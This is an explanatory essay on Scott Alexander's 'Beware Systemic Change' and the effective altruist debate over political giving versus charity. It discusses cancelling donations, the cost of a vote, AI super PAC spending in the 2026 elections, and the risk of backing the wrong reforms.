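# Scott Alexander's "Beware Systemic Change" and the effective altruist debate over politics and charity

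## What did "Beware Systemic Change" argue, and whom was it answering?

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, published the essay *Beware Systemic Change* on his blog Slate Star Codex in September 2015. It is about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Critics on the left had complained that the movement treated the symptoms of poverty and left unjust institutions alone. Several of its leading figures had answered that they fully supported changing institutions, but Alexander thought they should be more nervous about doing so.

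Effective altruism became known for marginal charity, which adds one more unit of a known good and leaves institutions as they are. The usual example is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, according to a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell cited in *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website. GiveWell directed $427 million to health and development work in its 2025 accounting year and estimated that the money would save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). The grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures have since raised their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

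Systemic change is harder to define, and a good part of the disagreement comes from that. The *systemic change* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines it as change to the practices or institutions customary throughout a political, social or economic system. Giving What We Can points out in *Go Big or Go Home* that it is not just a large amount of marginal change. Distributing a billion bed nets, for example, would still be marginal change.

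### The objection and the standard reply

Near the top of his post, Alexander quoted an objection from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's London Review of Books review of *Doing Good Better*, by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. MacAskill asks readers to think at the margin (what does one more doctor add, given the doctors already at work?) and counterfactually (what happens if I stay out of it?). Srinivasan (2015), in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, works through his example. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a forty-year career, but somebody else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to a bed-net charity over the same period could save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate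 much of the income.

The calculation assumes that banks, governments and the other doctors will carry on as before while one person looks for where they can do the most good. Srinivasan argued that people who reason this way treat the individual, "not the community, class or state", as the subject of moral theory. They will keep finding small, well-understood interventions while missing what large numbers of people could do together. A strike illustrates the problem, though the example is not hers. One worker who walks out alone achieves nothing, so a worker who takes everyone else's behaviour as given should stay at work and donate the day's wages, but if all the workers reason this way, there is no strike.

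Effective altruists do have an answer, which is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A very small chance of producing a very large benefit can be worth more than a certain small gain. MacAskill had even applied this to politics, in the case of an Oxford student considering a career in electoral politics. He calculated that politically ambitious students on the same course had historically had a one in thirty chance of becoming a member of Parliament. He multiplied that chance by the resources an average member controls and got an expected value of £8 million for the attempt, enough to justify it. Srinivasan doubted that anyone with less conventional ambitions would get the same approval. To calculate the expected value of a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary, MacAskill would need a value and a probability for a world unlike any that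 exists, and he has no way to get them.

In its strongest form, the objection is that effective altruism's calculations select only what looks enough like existing institutions to have a track record. Nothing in the method forbids radical politics, and Srinivasan said that effective altruism might in theory turn out to support revolution. But attempts to fix what she regarded as the deep sources of misery, including trade and finance, debt, war and the exploitation of labour, have no such record, so the calculations exclude them and the movement "leaves everything just as it is". She was not a hostile reader, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

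Robert Wiblin, a researcher at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published the standard reply, *Effective altruists love systemic change*, on 8 July 2015, before her review appeared. He found the criticism odd, because people who want whatever works best have no reason to rule out changing laws and institutions, and plenty of effective altruists were already working on them. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy. The website Open Borders was advocating far more migration from poor countries to rich ones. Representatives of Giving What We Can had met people in the British government to discuss making aid more effective, and other members were lobbying for animal-welfare regulation. Wiblin considered even earning to give neutral on systemic change, since someone who pays a campaigner's salary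 is working for the campaign too.

That list refutes the claim that effective altruists avoided politics. It is a much weaker answer to Srinivasan, because almost everything on it is a reform that existing governments and foundations already know how to consider. Wiblin acknowledged this, writing that few effective altruists were radicals and that he would rather tinker with market economies than rebuild them from scratch. The movement's current answer is more guarded. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the movement's website, gives lead regulation, immigration, land use and economic policy as examples, but describes work on overturning capitalism as "less common". It also notes that people disagree about whether particular changes would help or hurt, which is much closer to what worried Alexander.

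### Alexander's third position

Srinivasan and Wiblin disagreed over whether effective altruists pursued systemic change. Alexander took neither side. He wrote that he had no affiliation with the organised movement and that he believed its leaders when they said they favoured systemic change. He asked instead whether effective altruists should be wary of it, which neither Srinivasan nor Wiblin had done, though he pointed out that his title was "Beware" and not "Against".

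He also used the term in his own sense. His test was to ask why a good thing has not happened yet. Nearly everyone wants sick people to get well and hungry children to be fed, so if some stay sick or hungry, the reason is a lack of resources. He called such causes "man versus nature", after the plot types that American schoolchildren learn in English class; a plainer word is "uncontested". Raising the minimum wage is different because passing a law does not take a great deal of money. Many people think a higher minimum would hurt the economy or violate somebody's rights, and so far they are winning, or at least holding their own. He called this kind of cause "man versus man", which means it is contested and others spend effort to defeat it.

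Between these he put some less clear-cut cases. People across the political spectrum dislike corporate welfare, meaning government subsidies to companies, and Alexander says it survives because nobody has mustered the attention and organisation to make politicians drop it. Ending it therefore counts as uncontested, even though that takes legislation. Foreign aid is similar. Most people agree that UNICEF does good work for children abroad, but they disagree about whether the federal budget should pay for it.

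The corporate welfare example is weak, because companies that receive subsidies lobby to keep them and would oppose anyone who tried to abolish them. Alexander sorted causes by what people profess to believe. If the test is whether anyone will spend money to stop you, some of the political causes he treated as uncontested would count as contested.

Alexander's example of carbon emissions shows that whether a cause is contested depends on the means as well as the goal. Charles and David Koch, the American industrialists, opposed laws that would force emissions down. But Alexander wrote that they would have no objection if a private donor offered to fit scrubbers to every smokestack at no cost to the rest of the economy.

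None of this matches a division between politics and charity, as a grid shows. "Technical" here describes anything people bring about by supplying goods, research or engineering, without first having to win a vote.

| | Uncontested | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Political** | Ending corporate welfare | Raising the minimum wage |
| **Technical** | Handing out bed nets | Growing genetically modified crops |

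The grid's examples come from Alexander's post, though the grid itself does not. The post lists genetically modified crops and nuclear power among things that only foolish policy would obstruct. Developing a crop or building a reactor is technical work, but people organise to stop both. Alexander's warning applies to both cells in the right-hand column but not to the top left cell, where a fair number of the items on Wiblin's list are meant to fall.

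This makes the title a little misleading. Abolishing corporate welfare would be systemic change by the EA Forum's definition, but by Alexander's test it isn't something to beware of. The first commenter, Sniffnoy, suggested that "Beware campaigning for systemic change" would have been more accurate, since Alexander said little against the changes themselves.

Arden Koehler put the matter more exactly in August 2020, posting as Ardenlk in a comment under richard_ngo's *EA reading list* (2020), a list of Alexander's essays. Koehler thought that the post ran three distinctions together:

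- systemic against non-systemic change
- things that are hard to measure against things that are easy to measure
- controversial causes against causes that everyone regards as good or at least neutral

The three pairs don't have to go together. Preventing a pandemic, for example, is hard to measure, but hardly anyone opposes it. Koehler thought that controversy produces the danger Alexander feared, and that the other two pairs are mostly incidental. That seems right, because opponents who cancel out your spending, or recruits who leave your movement, are reacting to the side you took and would do the same if the results were easy to count.

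Koehler then checked what effective altruists had done in the five years since they promised to take systemic change seriously. Their priorities in 2020 included pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, artificial intelligence, factory farming and global health. Koehler thought the movement had shifted a lot towards causes that are hard to measure, but hardly at all towards controversial ones. The one clear exception was effective altruists' work on AI policy, which favoured the United States over China. Koehler was less sure whether factory farming counted as controversial, and it is a doubtful case because so many people make a living from it. One possible explanation was that most effective altruists already thought contested politics a poor use of their time. Another was that they were better than Alexander supposed at allowing for the chance that they were on the wrong side.

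In 2015 Alexander listed the risk from artificial intelligence among his uncontested causes, because even people who found it silly were happy to let others work on it. That may still be true of technical research, but it is no longer true of regulation. Rival networks of super PACs (US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries over AI regulation, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. A cause that was uncontested when Alexander wrote can become contested once people with money feel threatened by it.

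### Two arguments and a note of doubt

Part I of the post is mostly a dialogue in which Bob worries about systemic change and Alice resists. Bob argues that money on opposite sides of a political fight cancels out, that altruists are no more likely to pick the right side than investors are to beat the stock market, and that one error on the scale of Friedrich Engels's support for Karl Marx can outweigh many modest successes. In Part II, Alexander turns to the movement itself and argues in his own voice that political positions would drive off recruits who disagree with them, and that effective altruism might end up as one more think tank.

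Alexander gives Alice good points and never declares Bob the winner. But Bob has the last word, saying he is a coward and will stick to buying bed nets.

In an undated note later added to the top of *Beware Systemic Change*, Alexander wrote that after reading the comments he was "no longer sure I agree with Part I". Part II still seemed right to him, but as a drawback that other factors might outweigh. He remained worried but did not think he had a conclusive argument, and he did not know how to balance his support for some systemic causes against his fear of others. Citing the post as a case against political work without mentioning the note would overstate his position.

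Alexander also singles out one reader in the note, writing that "Buck's comment on morality seems important." That comment disputes Bob's stock-market comparison. An investor struggles to beat the market because thousands of others are chasing the same profits and have already bid up the price of anything good. Buck replied that there is an obvious "market inefficiency in morality", because most people do not share Buck's goals. Buck is a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they add to everyone's welfare and gives no extra weight to those who are near in place or time or who have minds like ours. Most people do give them extra weight, so the causes that look best to Buck should be badly short of money, and they are. Americans kill dozens of animals each a year without much thought, almost nobody pays to reduce the risk of human extinction, and local charities receive far more than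 international ones. Buck also gave a ruder version of the argument, in which most people are not really trying to help others at all and give mainly to look generous and trustworthy.

Another commenter, Alex Z, put the idea more clearly in financial terms. Some investments pay a higher return because they are hard to sell quickly. An investor who will never need to sell quickly can buy them and come out ahead by his own standards without being cleverer than anyone else, because his priorities are different.

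Alexander replied in the thread that moral questions do have complications that factual ones, such as whether communism will turn out well, lack. If there are no moral facts, then Buck wants to advance Buck's own values and knows better than anyone what those are, so the charge of arrogance doesn't apply. If there are moral facts, Buck still has to answer Bob's question of why Buck should be right about them and everyone else wrong. Buck answered by claiming to have spent a hundred times longer thinking about the subject than most people. John Schilling, another reader, replied that most people take their morals from a tradition whose thinkers had collectively spent far longer on the subject than Buck.

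Even if Buck is right, the comment rescues less of Part I than the note implies, because it concerns values and many political disputes are about predictions. Two people who both want the poor to earn more can still disagree about what a higher minimum wage would do to them, and the comment doesn't affect Bob's comparison in such cases. Unusual values are also most useful where everybody else is indifferent. A commenter called MicaiahC made this point about animals: hardly anyone would object to killing cows less painfully, but asking people to give up steak makes the fight man versus man again. People who fund research on extinction risk are working on a problem the rest of the world has neglected, while people who campaign against meat are asking others to give up something they want, and those others can spend their own money to oppose them.

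## Does money spent on opposite sides of a political fight cancel out?

Bob's first argument against political giving is that it wastes money. He imagines some effective altruists raising $10 million for the Democrats in the 2016 US presidential election while others raise $10 million for the Republicans, leaving the two parties where they started. At GiveWell's average of about $5,500 per life, that $20 million could have bought enough bed nets to save some 3,600 children. Bob uses money to keep the example simple, but he thinks volunteers' time and advocacy cancel out in the same way.

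Alexander concludes in *Beware Systemic Change* that altruists should promote the general norm "never spend resources on man vs. man conflicts". If both sides are equally likely to follow it, every fight turns out as it would have anyway, and everyone has more left for the sick and hungry.

The argument depends heavily on both sides keeping the norm. Suppose the Democratic donors keep it and the Republican donors don't. The Democratic donors have bought $10 million of bed nets and given their opponents a $10 million lead. They considered giving to the party only because they thought $10 million of political advantage was worth more than $10 million of nets, so by their own standards they have made a bad trade. The Republican donors can reason the same way. Each side does better by spending, whether or not the other does, but if both spend, both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists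 call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bob doesn't say who would enforce the norm. Effective altruists could perhaps enforce it among themselves, which would be enough in his example because the whole $20 million is theirs. But in most political fights, the opposing money comes from people outside the movement who don't know about the norm.

Alice disputes the even split. Effective altruists are mostly highly educated, lean left and share many moral assumptions, so she expects most of their money to go to one side. She gives no figures, but suppose that $18 million of the $20 million goes to the Democrats and $2 million to the Republicans. The Republican money cancels $2 million of the Democratic money, leaving $16 million. Her test is whether that $16 million does more good than giving the full $20 million to charity, so each remaining political dollar has to do at least 20/16, or 1.25, times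 as much good as a charitable one. The multiple rises to 2 with a split of $15 million to $5 million, and to 5 with $12 million to $8 million. In general, if a share *p* of the money goes to the favoured side, the multiple is 1/(2*p* − 1), which becomes infinite at Bob's even split.

I think Alice wins this exchange, and Bob moves on to the possibility that altruists will unite behind the wrong side. But neither considers how anyone else would respond. If the other party's supporters anticipate the $16 million and raise the same amount, there is no net gain.

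### What a vote costs

Whether political spending is worthwhile depends on how much good its net effect does. In *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change* (2019), Carl Shulman estimated this for US presidential elections. He drew on the statistician Andrew Gelman's work for the chance that one extra vote in a swing state decides the result, which is roughly 1 in 10 million. Voter turnout experiments suggested that each extra vote costs a campaign a few hundred dollars. The same money could instead go to a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which may do 100 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to somebody in a rich country.

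If a vote costs $300 and has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, a donor pays $3 billion, on average, for each election that changes hands. Giving that $3 billion to the malaria charity would do as much good as giving $300 billion to people in rich countries. Campaign spending therefore does as much good as the charity if the better candidate is worth $300 billion more to people in rich countries than the worse one, or about $900 per American if only Americans are counted. The $300 billion is roughly 1 percent of what the federal government spends in a four-year term. That doesn't seem an absurdly high bar, provided the donor has picked the right candidate.

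The price of a vote is the least certain number here, and the threshold rises in proportion to it. If a vote costs $3,000, the better candidate has to be worth $9,000 per American. The experiments Shulman cited tested ways to increase turnout. A commenter under his post warned that changing people's minds, the purpose of most political advertising, may be a different matter.

Shulman believed that the best-targeted political spending beats GiveWell's top charities, because elections affect foreign aid, science, AI policy and the risk of war between great powers. He thought this held only if donors chose candidates with those neglected issues in mind. But he also reported that Open Philanthropy had found its US policy causes rarely looked better than GiveWell-style charities, even in advance estimates.

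Shulman argued that politics should take either a very small share of effective altruist money or a very large one. Returns diminish steeply in a small field, where the first few million dollars pay for the best researchers and the obvious projects, and later millions pay for less. National politics already absorbs billions, so another $50 million hardly changes the price of a vote. A donor should therefore fund the small fields first, for as long as they do more good per dollar than politics. Once their returns have fallen to the political level, nearly every further dollar should go to politics, where returns stay flat. He made the same argument about cash transfers to the poor, which could also absorb the movement's entire budget without becoming much less effective. Close elections complicate the rule because they are worth more than ordinary ones, and a donor might do best to save up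 for them.

In 2019 animal advocacy and AI safety had budgets in the tens of millions, and Shulman put politics on the "very small" side. He expected that to change if those fields ever spent billions.

### Alexander and the almonds

That same year, Alexander asked in *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* why there was so little money in politics. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $5 billion on the 2018 US elections, while the American almond industry earned $12 billion a year. Including lobbying and think tanks raised the political total to only $9 billion.

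One explanation, which he took from the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, is that donations barely improve a candidate's chances and don't make the winner much more inclined to do what donors want. Alexander thought most research supported the claim about winning. If so, this is as much a problem for Alice as for Bob, because even an unopposed $16 million wouldn't achieve much. But he found it hard to believe that lobbying and advocacy were equally useless, and he preferred to blame a failure to coordinate. Someone who spends $2 on almonds gets $2 worth of almonds, but $2 for Bernie Sanders gets nothing unless millions of others give too. Alexander didn't want more money in politics. The puzzle interested him because he thought the same failure kept people from giving to charity.

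A commenter called nagydani gave an explanation much closer to Bob's, comparing elections to a dollar auction, in which people bid for a dollar bill and both the winner and the runner-up have to pay. If elections go to whoever spends more, and the loser gets no refund, they should settle into a pattern where either everybody spends very little or the two biggest spenders push each other to spend far more than the prize is worth. Low spending lasts as long as each side can credibly threaten to spend heavily if the other does. That threat gives people who dislike each other a reason to keep Bob's norm, which had lacked one.

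By 2025 Alexander believed that the cryptocurrency industry had broken the pattern. In *Tech PACs Are Closing In on the Almonds*, on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten, he described how the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, three times as much as the pro-Israel group AIPAC. It spent $10 million on attack ads against Katie Porter, a congresswoman who had criticised crypto and was running for the Senate. The ads didn't mention crypto. Porter came third. Alexander granted that she might have lost anyway, but he thought other politicians had taken her defeat as a warning.

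Now some of the same donors had started an AI super PAC, Leading the Future, and Alexander expected it to do the same to anyone who tried to regulate AI. He asked readers to donate to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and had announced his run for Congress that day. US law caps gifts to a candidate's own campaign at $7,000 per donor, by Alexander's figure, and candidates value that money more than a super PAC's because they control it. A thousand effective altruists giving the maximum could raise $7 million.

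This was a long way from Bob's bed nets, but it was less of a reversal than it looks, because Bob's norm was only worth keeping if both sides kept it, and Leading the Future had announced that it wouldn't. Alexander didn't make that argument, but he did hope a flood of donations would show "our side can hold their own", which is the credible threat in nagydani's auction.

### The fight over Alex Bores

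AI risk became a contested cause when the people worried about it turned from research to legislation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, traces the conflict to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI that the developer Anthropic tentatively supported and the governor vetoed. The super PAC Leading the Future followed in August 2025, with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs might never have appeared if Anthropic had not pushed for laws on advanced AI.

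Anthropic described the order of events differently. When it gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes Leading the Future, it pointed to the "vast resources" already flowing to opponents of regulation, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but the super PACs in the wider Public First network do spend on them. Each camp had reason to see its own spending as a response to the other's. If Kovacevich is right, political work on AI safety helped create the opposition it then had to outspend, and neither Bob's calculation nor Alice's includes that effect.

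Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future spent more than $7 million on ads against Bores before groups on the other side spent more than $10 million to support him.

Reports of the final sums differ, mostly because reporters counted different groups. They agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Public First's super PAC spent $13 million for him, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* has the same figure. Together these make up the $21.3 million that Sledge reported for the two networks. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC with donations from current and former OpenAI employees, added $285,000 for Bores. Most of the remaining support for him seems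 to have come from a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. Jenkins puts the total support at nearly $19 million, and City & State (2026), using Politico's count, puts it at around $18 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a higher figure for Public First alone, about $15 million. The best reading is $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, or $27 million in all.

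By Alice's subtraction, Bores had a net $11 million behind him, but he lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39.1 percent to 35, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Subtracting only the AI money is misleading, because Rogelberg mentions that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million in support of Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that makes about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him, which is close to Bob's example.

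Nobody knows how Bores would have done if none of these donors had spent money on the race. The $19 million and $18 million may have offset each other, or neither may have had any effect, and the result fits both explanations equally well. A useful comparison would need a similar candidate in a similar district whom both networks ignored, and there wasn't one. Kovacevich called the race the only one up to then in which both AI camps had fought each other.

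The race does show that Shulman's price per vote can't hold at this scale. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores finished within a few thousand votes of the seat. If the gap of 4.1 points was about 4,000 votes, roughly 100,000 people voted and some 35,000 of them chose Bores. At $300 a vote, $19 million alone should have bought him 63,000 votes. The assumption of flat returns may suit national politics, but it fits a single primary poorly. As danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* when the network was announced, the first ads tell voters who a candidate is, and later ones have to persuade people who already know.

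That essay also contains the best argument that equal spending on opposite sides doesn't have to cancel out. Spending by either camp makes AI a bigger issue. Polls show that most voters want more regulation, so the extra attention should help the side that wants it, whoever paid for the ads. Calvin went further in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), telling Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash carried him almost to victory. On the eve of the primary, Piper wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Fairshake's method had worked because few voters care about crypto, and that the same method was failing because many were starting to care about AI.

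Backlash is plausible, but Bores's rise doesn't prove it. He also had $19 million of friendly advertising and months of national news coverage, and as a state legislator who started in single digits, he had plenty of room to rise as voters learned his name. AI wasn't yet a top concern for most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it had gained more importance than any other.

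Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the two camps had spent $27 million on a choice between two supporters of AI regulation. That looks like an even bigger waste than Bob's, unless the money was meant to influence people outside the district, as Kovacevich thought it partly was. Leading the Future wanted to show legislators what happens to someone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted to show them that such a person gets help.

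Deterrence of this kind could matter far more than one seat, but it is much harder to observe, because a legislator can quietly decide not to write a bill. Some politicians have been openly defiant. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won a state senate election while denouncing AI super PACs. But such cases don't show how many others kept quiet. The Bores result supports either lesson, since he nearly won despite the industry's opposition but lost even with $19 million on his side.

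### The November results

The general election added more races without making the effect of the money much clearer. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race in November was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost. (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money.)

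Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama, which he won before losing in November. Both losses fit the national result, as Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of the Republicans whom either camp backed in the closest races lost, and many of them would have lost even if no AI money had been spent.

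Overall win rates are even less informative, because a group can easily build a good record by backing favourites. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

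Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If both camps now cut back, they will be following something like Bob's norm without having agreed to it. That arrangement would be fragile, because once one side stops advertising, the other side's next million dollars has more effect.

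## Can altruists tell which political changes will do good?

Alice answers the worry that donations to opposing sides would cancel out by predicting that most effective altruists would back the same side. Bob replies that they might back the wrong one. If the movement unites on every issue but chooses badly half the time, it will have spent its money on good and harm that roughly cancel out over the years.

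In *Beware Systemic Change*, Alice thinks this is ridiculous, because effective altruists wouldn't be flipping a coin. They would study the evidence on both sides and act only where they felt most certain. Bob answers that stock pickers do the same and still mostly fail to beat the market, because the price already reflects everyone else's research, an idea economists call the efficient market hypothesis. He asks why politics should be any different. To think you can do better just by meaning well and looking at evidence, "you'd have to believe that other people aren't even trying."

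### What corrects a wrong price

Share prices stay roughly right because mistakes cost money. An investor who notices that a share is too expensive can sell it or bet that it will fall, and the selling pushes the price down. Investors who keep getting it wrong lose their money and therefore their influence on prices.

Politics does little to reward people for being right or penalize them for being wrong. A voter who works out the true effect of a higher minimum wage gets the same minimum wage as everybody else, and one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that the voter has no financial reason to do the work. Someone who gets it wrong still has a full vote next time. *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença, 2024), a plan for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a similar problem with policy advice. Governments of poor countries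 often can't pay for independent advisers, and the outsiders who offer advice may also be their lenders or trading partners.

Alice is right that there is no efficient market hypothesis for politics, but that helps her less than it seems to. In an efficient market, someone who picks shares at random pays a fair price for each and earns about what everyone else earns. A donor who guesses in politics has no such protection, and gets no regular profits and losses to show whether they are any good at it.

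Alice also argues that some people are obviously wrong. Half of Americans are creationists, which she compares to a stock market where half the investors have put everything into perpetual motion. Bob replies that there is little left to gain on creationism, since any curriculum that federal politics could plausibly affect already teaches evolution. This reply works less well for Alice's later examples, which include mass incarceration and opposition to nuclear power, and Bob says only that he sympathises.

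Bob's better point is about which mistakes educated people are likely to make. He cites the "streetlight effect", named after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there, and applies it to gay marriage. Somebody can count the people who regret not being able to marry, ask how distressed they are and convert the answer into years of healthy life. The strongest conservative argument, as he sees it, is that gay marriage reinforces a long shift from marriage as a partnership for raising children to marriage as a celebration of romance. Nobody has a unit for measuring that shift, so people who like data may ignore it and choose the side whose benefits they can count. Bob hasn't shown that the conservative argument is correct, and being hard to measure doesn't make a harm large. But he has given a reason why well-educated altruists might all make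 the same mistake, which would make their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

### Engels and the cost of one mistake

Bob then says that in the 1920s nearly all educated, scientifically minded people admired the Soviet Union, and he and Alice would have ended up giving everything they had to the Bolsheviks. Alice replies that the smart people were wrong once, and Bob offers eugenics as a second example.

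"Nearly all" is an exaggeration. The philosopher Bertrand Russell visited Russia in 1920 and came home a critic of the Bolsheviks, so it was possible to judge them correctly at the time. Bob also leaves out successes, such as educated reformers' campaigns against slavery. We can't work out from two disasters how often reformers are wrong. Bob concedes that clever people may do no worse than anybody else, but he worries about how large the errors can be.

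His main example is Friedrich Engels, who went back to work at a Manchester company partly owned by his father. Engels disliked the job but used the income to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*, which Bob calls earning to give. Engels was a brilliant judge of talent who found the most influential thinker of his era and paid for work that would not otherwise have existed. Bob thinks the result was mass murder on a global scale with no lasting benefit, which would make effective altruism's whole historical record negative if Engels counts as part of it.

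Blaming Engels for deaths under communism assigns a lot of responsibility to one donor. Lenin, Stalin and Mao made their own decisions, and some kind of revolution might have happened without *Das Kapital*. But Bob's argument doesn't depend on Engels bearing all the blame. If communist governments killed 20 million people, a low estimate, and Engels's money was responsible for 1 percent of that, his share is 200,000 deaths. By comparison, GiveWell expected its entire 2025 giving to save 86,000 lives.

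A simple formula shows why the size of the errors matters so much. It is an illustration and does not come from the post. Let *p* be the probability that a reform is good, *G* the gain if it is and *H* the harm if it isn't:

expected value = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Suppose a donor is right 80 percent of the time, but a mistake does five times as much harm as a success does good. If *G* is the good done by a success, the expected value is 0.8*G* − 0.2 × 5*G*, or −0.2*G*, so the donor makes the world worse on average. To break even, they would have to be right five times out of six. If a mistake did 20 times as much harm as a success did good, they would have to be right about 95 percent of the time.

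Alice would keep *H* small by leaving "capitalism" versus "communism" alone and sticking to well-understood reforms with fairly predictable effects. She thinks a little more humility than Engels had might be enough. This is a good answer, and Bob doesn't dispute the principle, but he sees no sign of the humility. He cites open borders, which many of his friends supported by sharing jokes about how stupid the opponents were. One of the policy's most intelligent advocates had doubted that the American political system could survive it, but people kept arguing about whether immigrants lower wages, a question that is easier to study.

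### Finding out that you were wrong

Engels died in 1895, twenty-two years before the Russian Revolution, so he never saw what Bob blames him for. This suggests an argument about feedback loops, meaning ways to see the results of an action soon and clearly enough to correct it. Alexander's post never makes this argument, but it often comes up in the wider debate.

Health charities often get good feedback on whether their work helps. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others and compare how many children fall ill. A charity can return a year later to see whether families still use the nets, and a donor can stop donating if they don't. Even this feedback is incomplete, because nobody can identify which children the nets saved. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) cites a large randomised trial which found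 that mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14 percent. A charity is now giving the drug to infants in Burkina Faso.

A national reform usually has no comparison group. Sri Lanka's economy shrank by 9.5 percent over 2022 and 2023, and poverty doubled to more than 25 percent. According to O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença, a government ban on importing synthetic fertilisers and pesticides made the crisis worse. But tourism had also fallen after a bombing in 2019, and government revenue was declining. Without a comparable country that had no such ban, nobody can say exactly how much of the damage the ban caused.

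Recognizing a mistake may not help if nobody can undo it. A commenter under Carl Shulman's *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change* recalls that in 2013 Alexander described military strikes as potentially an extremely cheap way to help foreigners, assuming that the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi had made life in Libya about 10 percent better. Another commenter links to a page archived in July 2015, in which Alexander agreed that the intervention had turned out badly and said he was no longer comfortable endorsing similar ones, but his change of mind did not help Libya.

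Good feedback can raise the expected value of backing a reform even if the donor's judgement is no better. Suppose the donor who is right 80 percent of the time can spot a bad reform early and stop it after a tenth of the harm. *H* then falls from 5*G* to 0.5*G*, and the expected value in the formula rises from −0.2*G* to 0.7*G*.

Many policies can be tested or reversed. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, describe a partnership between a think tank they support and the US National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding risky research. When one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't, economists can compare the two. Legislatures can also repeal laws. The fund has a three-year term, partly because its founders thought this was long enough to see signs of progress and short enough to change course.

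But early signs can mislead. Berger and Reid count New York City's "City of Yes" zoning reform as a success, and the city's planners expect it to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, but builders could fall short of that forecast. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença warn that meetings between advisers and ministers may not affect a decision, and that a government may pass a law and never carry it out. They accept that they may never know whether a grant helped growth, and that some grants may support policies that harm it. The changes that most worried Bob, such as abolishing capitalism, are the hardest to pilot, because nobody can try them in one county and compare the results with the county next door.

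### Betting on growth

In 2020 some effective altruists argued that the movement was too attached to aid that randomised trials could test. They said that the largest reductions in poverty, such as those in China and South Korea, came from economic growth, and that health aid such as bed nets does not explain why Denmark is richer than Uganda. They concluded that research and advocacy for better economic policy might do far more good than health charities.

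Their main calculation came from the development economist Lant Pritchett. India's economic reforms led to two spurts of growth that together produced about $3.6 trillion in extra output. The think tank ICRIER, which the Ford Foundation partly funded, had helped create the conditions for good policy. Pritchett supposes that the foundation gave $36 million and makes two guesses about what the money achieved.

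| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an effective think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Added chance of reform from having the think tank | 10% | 1% |
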